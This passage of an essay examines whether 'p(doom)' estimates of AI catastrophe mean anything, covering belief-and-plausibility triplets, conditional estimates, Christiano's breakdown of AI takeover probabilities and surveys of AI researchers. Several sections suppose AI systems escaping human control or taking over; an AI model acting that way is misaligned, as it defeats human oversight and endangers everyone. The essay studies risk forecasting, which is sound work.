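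### A danger nobody can measure

These objections to using probability don't make AI any safer. Marcus argues that people who dismiss the risk because nobody can estimate it are confusing what people can know with what can happen. Nobody can give a precise probability that synthetic biology will cause a catastrophe either, and he thinks that is no reason to skip precautions. He finds it hard to construct a realistic scenario in which every human dies, but he puts little weight on this because people once couldn't imagine heavier-than-air flight or nuclear weapons.

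Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. In their best answer, a footnote, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. But that is a principle about government rather than evidence about AI, and someone who instead puts the burden on companies building a possibly dangerous technology can agree that nobody can estimate the risk and still support the restrictions.

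Institutions can act without a headline probability. Cosmos Institute mentions funding several approaches at once, starting with cheap, reversible measures, and deciding in advance what observable harm would trigger a stronger response. Governments fund pandemic preparedness in much the same way. These practices reduce the damage from a bad guess, but someone still has to decide how much money goes to pandemics and how much to AI.

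### What a probability leaves out

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks critics expect a probability to convey how much evidence lies behind it, which it was never meant to do. His 2024 Astral Codex Ten post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, compares a fair coin, a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process. That process could be a coin, a roulette wheel or a presidential election, with its outcomes sorted into two groups and arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% in every case, although the person giving it knows a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unidentified process. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask.

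He says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. He thinks most people find this absurd because they do know something. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, but AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He thinks people should weigh such considerations and then give the result as a percentage.

That is a fair defence of reporting a belief. The 50% figure is less convincing, because it depends on counting exactly two outcomes. If the question is whether AI will destroy the world, badly damage it or leave it intact, the same reasoning gives each outcome a probability of one third. Grossi's calculations have the same problem.

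Alexander offers to call such figures "shmrobabilities" if anyone insists they aren't really probabilities, and to use them in exactly the same way. His main example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time. An oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Cosmos Institute replies that renaming the numbers doesn't resolve the dispute. If the number is a rough heuristic, people should stop putting it into expected-value calculations, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for serious policy inputs. Samotsvety's 17% meets those standards because the team has made many other forecasts that people could check. A 20% chance of extinction seems credible because it resembles those forecasts, but it has no comparable record behind it.

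Alexander also denies that people use p(doom) as a substitute for thinking. He compares citing Yoshua Bengio's 20% with citing climatologists' belief in global warming, since both direct the listener to experts with arguments. The comparison accurately describes how people cite experts, but climatologists have also tested many of their arguments against measured temperatures. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object to the quality of the AI forecasts and to governments relying on them.

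### Belief and Plausibility

Alexander leaves it to the listener to ask about the evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, proposes making that question part of every risk assessment. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the sides. Probability handles randomness well, but Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance.

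His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. There are three reasonable answers to questions about rolling a star:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence in favour. One side out of six definitely has a star, so it is 1/6.
- **Probability**, estimated from the sides that are visible, is 1/3.
- **Plausibility** is whatever the evidence has not ruled out. Only two sides are definitely blank, so it is 4/6.

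Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty of catastrophe, *N* is certainty of no catastrophe, *I* is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*). For the die, with a star in place of catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Very different states of knowledge can therefore produce the same probability. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 0.25. The first expert has no ignorance left and has substantial evidence against catastrophe, so its Plausibility is also only 0.25. The second knows almost nothing and so has hardly any evidence against catastrophe, which makes its Plausibility 0.997. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both cannot tell which expert is the informed one.

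Lohn suggests that this could explain some disagreements. He cites a study in which, he says, a worried group put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports 20% and 0.12%. The sceptics could have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Their probabilities would then differ by a factor of 250 even though their Belief in catastrophe was identical. Lohn admits that this probably isn't what happened. The worried group was swayed by the fact that more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so the two groups probably did differ in Belief.

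### Two experts who disagree

Lohn also shows how to combine experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%, and that both regard the remainder as certainty that it won't happen. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The method multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both expect no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
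- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

The analyst then has to decide how to treat the 0.29 of conflict. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance, with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other values by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. This combined figure is lower than either expert's because the rule treats the experts as independent sources of strong evidence against catastrophe.

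Other readings of the same two experts lead to very different results:

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The same | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| They are evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
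| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Belief in catastrophe varies about tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.32. Under Dempster's rule, trusting the experts less nearly doubles this Belief, because it weakens their evidence against catastrophe.

Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and that some produce paradoxes. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a brain tumour and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives meningitis the remaining 1%. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes meningitis certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Both rules also require independent experts. For experts who have read the same articles, as people in AI safety usually have, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like an average.

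### Where the judgment goes

Belief and Plausibility still depend on subjective judgment. Lohn calls them, like probability, "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and says policymakers should be equally sceptical of both. An expert who can't justify a 20% chance of catastrophe will also struggle to justify *C* = 0.001 and *N* = 0.003. Tripling *C* to 0.003 would raise the probability from 25% to 50%. The analyst must also judge how reliable each expert is and how to treat conflict. Lohn hopes reliability may be easier to assess than the truth of a claim, as it can be with a witness in court. But nobody can learn how often predictions of extinction are wrong, as courts can with witnesses' testimony.

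The pair of numbers can also leave a decision open. Suppose a policy is worth adopting if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1%. For the expert who knows almost nothing, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, so one is below the threshold and the other is above it. The official has learned how little evidence there is, but still needs a rule for acting under ignorance. Lohn expects high Plausibility may motivate more aggressive policy. It may also mislead, since few newspaper readers would understand "99.7% plausible" to mean that experts have almost no evidence either way.

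Lohn's practical advice is easier to accept than his arithmetic. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those questions would distinguish the two experts who both gave 25%, and asking them doesn't require Dempster's rule. Lohn says his main aim is to help people think and talk about risk. He does not claim that his measures are more accurate than probability, and notes that they may be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

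### Scenarios in place of forecasts

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and newspaper columnist Tim Harford doubts that even an accurate number would be much use. He accepts that forecasts help where data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather, but argues that in many other cases an accurate forecast is both unlikely and insufficient.

Harford takes his example from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book *Scenarios*. Van der Heijden met planners from a large mainframe manufacturer who had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what form that computing would take in the 1980s and 1990s. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but much of the demand would be for laptops and games consoles, and the company sold mainframes. Harford says the planners should have thrown away their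 graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

A p(doom) doesn't show which disaster someone has in mind or how it could be prevented. If two people both say 10%, one may be thinking of a terrorist using AI to design a virus and the other of an AI system that escapes human control. Safeguards in laboratories that make DNA might help against the terrorist but do little about the escaped system. Describing how each disaster would unfold shows where people could intervene.

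Scenarios can mislead too, because a vivid story, like those Tetlock's pundits told, can seem more likely than it is. The mainframe example doesn't count against numbers in general, because the planners measured the wrong thing. If they had forecast the share of computing that would still run on mainframes in 1990, they would have come to the question they missed.

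## The case for keeping probability but changing the question

Some of the people most worried about AI have a complaint about p(doom) that resembles Harford's about the mainframe planners. They are willing to put a probability on an unprecedented event, and several have done so in public, but they think "doom" is a bad choice of event.

### Which event, by when, given what

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things people may mean by the term:

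- AI kills everyone within five to ten years.
- AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years.
- Everyone dies soon after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental work.
- Everyone dies soon after somebody builds superintelligence.

King says there are about ten more versions. Each depends on a different issue. Two people arguing about the next five to ten years need to settle whether today's language models can lead to AGI. If they are arguing about what happens after superintelligence, that question no longer matters, and they need to settle how hard it would be to give such a system the right goals.

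A commenter on King's post imagines how this goes wrong. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that people will probably lose control of their future to AI. Bob takes "doom" to mean that everybody dies, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks people will probably stay in control, when he actually thinks they are 95% likely to lose it and accepts that in exchange for AI. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether building AI is worth losing control.

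Using the philosophers' definition doesn't solve this. Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, points out that a catastrophe can be existential, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the word, without killing everyone. If AI took the 4 billion galaxies within reach and left humanity the Solar System, that would be an existential catastrophe, though many people would not call it doom. Nathan Barnard made a similar complaint on LessWrong. One person may be imagining an AI that takes people apart for their atoms, and another a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everyone lives well. Whether the second future is a catastrophe depends partly on how bad it is if happy people who could have existed never do. So two people could agree about everything that will happen and still report very different p(doom)s.

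Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI who attacked p(doom) as a "dumb meme" in a 2026 LessWrong essay, thinks people often don't notice that they need to define their terms when they answer. He doesn't mind a vague statement like "I'm worried about AI", because everyone can hear that it's vague, but "p(doom) = 40%" sounds clear, so nobody asks what it means. Harms has met people who put their p(doom) at roughly zero even though they think AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity, because they think it would keep a few thousand humans for science.

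King also thinks numbers are bad rhetoric. Most people find both explicit probabilities and extinction by AI odd, and King expects them to reject the two together. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change did well enough without making the public argue about probability theory, so King would tell a general audience that companies are gambling with everyone's lives on an unproven technology. King calls the post "complete speculation", and there is some evidence the other way. In September 2026 Axios reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard a 10% p(doom) as a safety alarm, much as they would if the figure came from an aircraft maker.

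### Two people who both say 30%

Evan Hubinger's statement of September 2026, which Harford quotes as a sign that the term has gone mainstream, was clearer than most. It specified an event (AI killing all humans) and a deadline (the next decade) but no condition, and that omission alone can make a number almost useless.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that doom means human extinction by 2100 and that superintelligence is the only way it could happen. Then

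P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom given superintelligence)

Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will build superintelligence, and is certain that it would kill everyone. Ben is certain that someone will build it, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will kill everyone. Multiplying the two probabilities gives each of them a p(doom) of 30%.

Ann and Ben disagree about nearly everything a government would want to know. Ann expects safety research to fail, so she thinks people will survive only if nobody builds superintelligence. Ben expects efforts to stop its development to fail, so he would spend the money on making it safe. Ann thinks a successful ban would lose nothing, because there is no safe superintelligence to give up. Ben thinks it would lose a 70% chance of one, along with any cures and wealth it would bring. If a company credibly announced that it was six months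 from superintelligence, Ann's estimate would rise to nearly 100%, while Ben's would stay at 30%.

Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate is much more informative when broken into its parts. He put the chance of human-level AI at 50% and the chance of an attack by it or with it at over 50%, which together give more than 25%. He then lowered the total by estimating a "maybe 50 per cent" chance that people could hold off such attacks. If all three were exactly 50%, the result would be 12.5%. To reach 20%, the chance of an attack has to be about 80%, which is consistent with his estimate of over 50%.

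If human-level AI arrives, the first 50% becomes 100%, and Bengio's p(doom) would double to 40% even if he had learned nothing new about how dangerous it is. Fortune (2026) reported that he had become more optimistic because of a proposed design for AI that has no goals of its own and only makes honest predictions. That should lower the chance of an attack. A single updated number would combine these two changes, and if they cancelled out, he would seem not to have changed his mind.

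Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also treats the danger as a product of separate probabilities, which he suggests getting from a poll of experts. He would multiply each expert's answers together before averaging across experts, and the order matters. Suppose one expert gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging the answers for each step first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to only 25%. A table of average answers to separate questions can therefore badly understate the experts' average estimate of the overall danger.

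Paul Christiano's figures from April 2023 separate outcomes where Bengio's separate steps.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| of which: systems that people built | 15% |
| of which: later systems that AI built | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| of which: because of a takeover | 11% |
| of which: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
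| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. Less than half of Christiano's "doom" involves AI taking over, and in half of the takeovers most people survive. Work on making AI obedient might reduce the 22% but would do little to prevent a war between governments whose AI obeyed them perfectly. He warns that the figures have "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, but even estimates this rough are more useful broken down by outcome than as a single total.

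### Yudkowsky's five objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky spent two decades telling people to stop swapping "AI timelines", their guesses about when advanced AI would arrive, at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, he complains, they started swapping p(doom)s. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, which a LessWrong user posted in December 2025 partly to correct the impression that he had invented the habit, reproduces his five objections:

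1. The useful quantity is the probability of doom given some course of action.
2. People with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen.
3. The numbers are rough log-odds, and people may damage their own thinking by forcing intuitions into that form.
4. Most people lack the basic training in calibration they would need to give a meaningful answer.
5. In practice the number serves as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

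Ann and Ben are enough to establish the first two, but the third needs some explanation. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), a convenient scale for beliefs because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. A probability of 50% is 0 on this scale, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% is about 4.6. The step from 90% to 99% is thus slightly bigger than the step from 50% to 90%, yet somebody whose intuition is "very likely" can't tell whether to say 90% or 99%.

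Yudkowsky has long held this view. In 2008 he advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities, and wrote that "numbers should come from numbers". He hasn't always followed this advice, and public lists now put his estimate at over 95%. One participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that he had never seen Yudkowsky properly defend the idea that numbers make thinking harder, and that numbers have the obvious advantage of letting people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Christiano's table supports this reply, because anyone can add up its parts and confirm that they don't exceed the total.

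The point about training is stronger, and it fits the overconfidence that Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found in poor forecasters who had to produce numbers.

Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, refuses to give a number. He told an interviewer that he was not very confident in any number he might give, and that routinely asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are. Low confidence is a weak reason to refuse, since he could have given a wide range. But he is probably right about the effect of asking, because an audience that hears every guest give a percentage will assume that the percentage is the main thing to find out.

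### Counting the same opinion twice

Harms raises an objection that Yudkowsky's list leaves out. Some people give an estimate based only on their own reasoning, while others adjust for what their colleagues think. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations from scientists, in 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the risk at more than 50%, but at 10% to 20% once he took other people's views into account.

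The adjustment causes trouble when somebody averages the answers. Harms uses the example of guessing the number of beans in a jar. One person writes down 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, sees the first guess and settles on 3,000. This correction may well be sensible, but the average of the two written guesses is 2,000, when the average of the independent guesses would have been 3,000. The first person's opinion gets three-quarters of the weight. Anyone who averages Hinton's lower figure with his colleagues' makes the same mistake.

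Harms would rather ask people what evidence has changed their minds. The strength of that evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. His example is a natural pessimist called Gloomer, who starts out at 99 to 1 in favour of extinction, odds based on nothing in particular. Gloomer then hears about a promising safety technique and moves to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is now 90%, but that number largely reflects his initial pessimism. If asked what changed his mind, he would describe the technique and say that he thinks it improves the odds of survival by a factor of 11.

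This is the best argument for replacing "what's your p(doom)?" with "what would change it?", a suggestion made by one participant in the LessWrong discussion. The answer ought to be a crux, or at least something the other person can look up. But it may not show how high someone thinks the risk is. Gloomer's news about the technique would make him sound like an optimist, even though he still expects to die. A minister deciding whether a policy is worth its cost needs to know how high the risk is as well as whether it is rising or falling.

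*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong reply to the critics, defends the number for roughly the same reason Shapira does: it is a quick way to find out which conversation to have. The writer asks people who work at AI companies for their p(doom). If the answer is 80%, they can discuss what somebody in that job ought to do about it. If it is under 1%, the writer concludes that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways", and may try explaining them. That conclusion assumes the arguments are good, but the writer has still found the disagreement by asking. The writer agrees that the number is not very useful between two people who already know the basics.

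### Adding the condition

The simplest repair is to ask for the probability of catastrophe *if* somebody builds superintelligence. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives an overall figure of about 80%, and says that the other 20% comes mostly from the chance that the American government prevents anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. This implies that survival is very unlikely if companies press on, which the 80% figure alone doesn't show.

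Harms and Shapira ran into the same problem in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, an episode of *Doom Debates* from November 2025. Harms gave a range of 80% to 95% but insisted that it applied only if the world kept "charging forth". Shapira said his own figure was 50% because he had already averaged over futures with and without a pause. If Shapira accepted Harms's range and saw no danger in a pause, his 50% would imply a 53% to 63% chance of charging ahead. But he might instead think that AI is less dangerous than Harms does, and we can't tell from their estimates alone which explanation is right.

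The condition needs careful wording. The December 2025 post suggests separating overall p(doom) from p(doom) if someone builds superintelligence soon, "under present conditions using present techniques". A participant objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the answer could greatly overstate the risk, and people would then quote it as a forecast. That worry is realistic, because it is easy to quote Tegmark's figure of over 90% without its condition.

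A bigger change is to ask for the probability of catastrophe with and without a stated policy, which would supply the two figures the threshold rule requires. Christiano tried this. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% with realistic efforts to prevent it and perhaps 50% with no policy effort, but found it hard to say what "no effort" meant. His version included AI companies selling systems to armies and the police, but no new laws against AI. He soon revised the 50% to cover only takeover by systems that people build, for which his ordinary figure was 15%. He also said that an eventual takeover might be 80% to 90% likely if nobody ever made any effort to prevent it.

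The person Christiano was talking to had said 95% or more. That estimate was only for worlds in which whatever measures people tried proved inadequate, and it is hard to see how such a world could turn out well. Christiano thought they still disagreed about how hard the problem was, but a good part of the gap between 50% and 95% came from this condition, even though both people were trying to be precise.

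The word "given" can also mislead, because it is ambiguous. The probability of catastrophe given a treaty could mean the risk in futures where governments sign one, or the risk if a treaty came into force tomorrow. Governments might sign only after a terrifying accident. Futures with a treaty could then be more dangerous than those without one, even if the treaty reduced the risk in every future where it was signed.

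Giving a range is an easier change, but ranges can mean different things. Scott Aaronson's 5–50% depends on how people define doom. Christiano's 33–66% reflects the same belief expressed on different days. Lists put Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, at 10–90%, but those figures mark the limits of what he considered reasonable. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of a takeover below 10% or above 90% if transformative AI arrived very soon.

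### A policy in place of a percentage

Yudkowsky would drop the percentage and ask for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction, with "nothing" as an acceptable answer. This would distinguish Ann from Ben, since Ann would say that nobody may build superintelligence and Ben would describe how to build it safely.

One participant in the discussion answered the question for a world in which AGI was about to arrive, and the answer depended on how much computing power AGI would need. If it would take models far larger than today's, the minimum policy would be a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States would enforce by military treaty. If somebody could build it with a training run costing less than $50 million, perhaps no policy would be enough. A listener learns more from this answer than from any p(doom) about how the participant expects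 AI to develop, and also learns what evidence might change the recommendation.

Others found the question nearly as unclear as the one it replaces. It doesn't specify whose policy is meant, which could be a United Nations treaty, American regulation, or a plan that somebody magically puts into the heads of twenty people at each of the top twenty labs. It may have no answer, because if any one of thirteen policies would work, none of them is necessary. The question is also all or nothing, but a policy might leave a 10% or 1% chance of extinction, and Yudkowsky doesn't say which would count as preventing it.

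A defender said this last complaint was like asking how to fix a door, being told to replace the hinge, and objecting that a new hinge only has a certain probability of working. The reply was that doors are much easier than the future. Asking in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years would not have produced a sensible answer. It would have been better to ask what would make peace more likely. Preventing an AI catastrophe looks much more like keeping the peace than fixing a door, because it depends on how rival governments and companies respond.

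Participants suggested revising the question to count a policy as sufficient if extinction by AI would no longer be near the top of civilisation's list of priorities, or if the risk fell to about the background risk of nuclear war. Both versions reintroduce a probability. The same estimate can be used to ask how much risk remains under a given policy or which policy would reduce the risk to a given level. The wording should also specify extinction *by AI* because, as the LessWrong user hadad pointed out in November 2026, even a complete halt to AI would leave other ways to die out, such as the release of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

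All these replacements take longer to answer than p(doom), which is short enough for a tweet or a conversation at a party. In 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. One was about the chance of losing most of the future's value because too little technical safety research was done, and the other was about the chance of losing it because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. In 2023 he produced a much more detailed chart for recording people's views. According to the December 2025 post, the chart is too complex to be useful except as a one-off survey.

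## Whether surveys measure a stable belief

Survey researchers can ask thousands of people a longer and more careful question than they would hear in casual conversation. But many respondents have never tried to put a number on the chance of extinction. Some will report a probability they already had in mind, while others will make one up on the spot, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which are which.

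Researchers can test whether a survey measures a stable belief by varying the elicitation, which is the wording and answer format they use to ask for a probability. If people held the belief before they were asked, their answers should stay the same when the question changes but its meaning doesn't. They should also never give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, just as nobody should think they are more likely to be run over by a red car than by a car.

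### Four ways to ask AI researchers

Katja Grace's team built this kind of variation into its October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). The team looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

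All respondents considered the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five kinds of outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later in the survey, each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

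| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 60%. Their median is 5%, but their mean is 16.6%, and nearly three-quarters of the total comes from one person. A journalist could therefore accurately report either 5% or 16% as AI researchers' estimate of the risk.

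The answers to the question about control are hard to reconcile with settled beliefs. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, since people might also use perfectly obedient AI to cause it. The answers should therefore be lower than those to the question about AI advances in general, but they were higher, as they had been in the 2022 survey. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but chance alone would produce a gap this big between the means less than 1% of the time. Naming a cause probably raised the answers by making the disaster easier to imagine.

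The answers to the "extremely bad" question are even odder, because almost everyone who answered it also answered one of the other three. Extremely bad outcomes include extinction, so they should be at least as likely as extinction or disempowerment, unless respondents expected weaker AI to do much of the damage. Yet the mean was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and nearly 17% across the three extinction questions. Having to make five answers add up to 100% may have lowered the first figure, or the questions in between may have raised the second.

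Wording mattered even more when the researchers forecast dates. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047, but of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. When the question was about tasks, researchers who had to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects count against the accuracy of the answers.

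The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. It is a little surprising that it didn't move between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer and the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The steady median may reflect a stable opinion in the profession, or researchers may choose 5% because it is a convenient round number for something unlikely but worth worrying about. It also can't show whether an individual researcher would give the same answer twice.

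Grace ran the survey again in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for something more recent than the 2023 figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the new results should be out soon. In June 2026 the AI Impacts FAQ still described them as "coming soon", and they do not appear to have been published since.

### The 85% who did not answer

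In the FAQ in 2025, Grace responded to the common complaint that worried researchers were more likely to fill in the survey. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of it. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and another 5% had then skipped the extinction question, the corrected median would still be 5%.

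Grace's best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Respondents rated how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. The headline figure is the same without committed worriers, so they can't have produced it.

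That deals with people who took part because they were worried, but not with people who stayed away because they thought the subject was silly. In 2024, Grace's team gave a link to people who declined so they could explain why. Two of the twelve who used it said they wanted to prevent harm they expected such research to do. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of people are too few to draw conclusions from.

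A modest difference between the people who responded and those who didn't could move the median. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone Grace contacted would be below 5%. A gap of nine percentage points is plausible when 85% of the answers are missing.

Other gaps in the sample may have lowered the median instead. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. The true median might be 3% or 7%, but it is very unlikely to be low enough to contradict the survey's main finding that a large share of AI researchers see some danger.

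### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

All of this assumes that someone who types "5%" means something close to 5%. The strongest evidence against that comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated such risks. When asked for percentages, the 912 college graduates recruited online gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

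The researchers then gave the same group a different form. It began with about ten events of known probability, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then asked respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The new AI median is 600,000 times smaller than the earlier 2%, or 1 in 50.

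The researchers hadn't given respondents any news about AI, and no such news could have changed so many people's estimates by so much. Most of these respondents can't have had a particular probability in mind before anyone asked.

But the new form changed both the format of the answer and the examples that came before it. Testing the two changes separately would take four versions of the question, and the published results cover two.

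| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| **No examples** | 2% | no result |
| **Examples of rare events** | no result | 1 in 30 million |

The format of the question could explain part of the difference. People generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), though the two are equal. Someone who wants to convey a small risk might therefore give a lower probability when answering in odds. Percentages are also awkward for very rare events. To give the odds answer as a percentage, a respondent would have had to type 0.0000033%, and people seldom see percentages that small in everyday life.

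Ezra Karger describes more direct evidence about the examples in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. When his team removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest probability left. Karger says this could mean that they were badly calibrated, or that they were just trying to say the risk was very low. In the second case, they did have a belief before the question, but it was closer to "about as unlikely as anything you can name" than to a number, and they expressed it as 2% or 1 in 30 million because of the form.

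A third possible cause is that the same people had already answered the question once. Someone who said 2% and was then asked again, this time with a list of freak accidents attached, might reasonably suspect that the researchers thought 2% was too high.

Answers also differ when a survey offers words instead of numbers. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. That question had no deadline and went to different people, but the result is hard to reconcile with a typical answer of 2%, let alone 1 in 30 million.

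The lower figure isn't necessarily people's real belief, because the examples may have lowered their answers as arbitrarily as the percentage format had raised them. The figure of 1 in 15 million is for extinction from *any* cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, yet it is less than a tenth of Ord's estimate for asteroids alone. Salotti's estimate for asteroids is much lower and would fit within that total.

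Karger thinks researchers could find out which format works better by asking about rare events with a known frequency, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. In 2024 his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on how people forecast unlikely events. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. But a format that works for these events may not work for the end of the world.

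### Would experts move too?

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the researchers' 5% really means something tiny. Someone whose honest guess was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant something tiny. As far as Grace knows, the enormous drop has turned up only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.

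These replies work well against the idea that people round tiny numbers up, but less well against the idea that they had no number in mind to begin with. A researcher who thinks "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" may say 5% when asked for a number from 0 to 100. After reading the odds of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president, the same researcher might express the same thought as 1 in 10,000.

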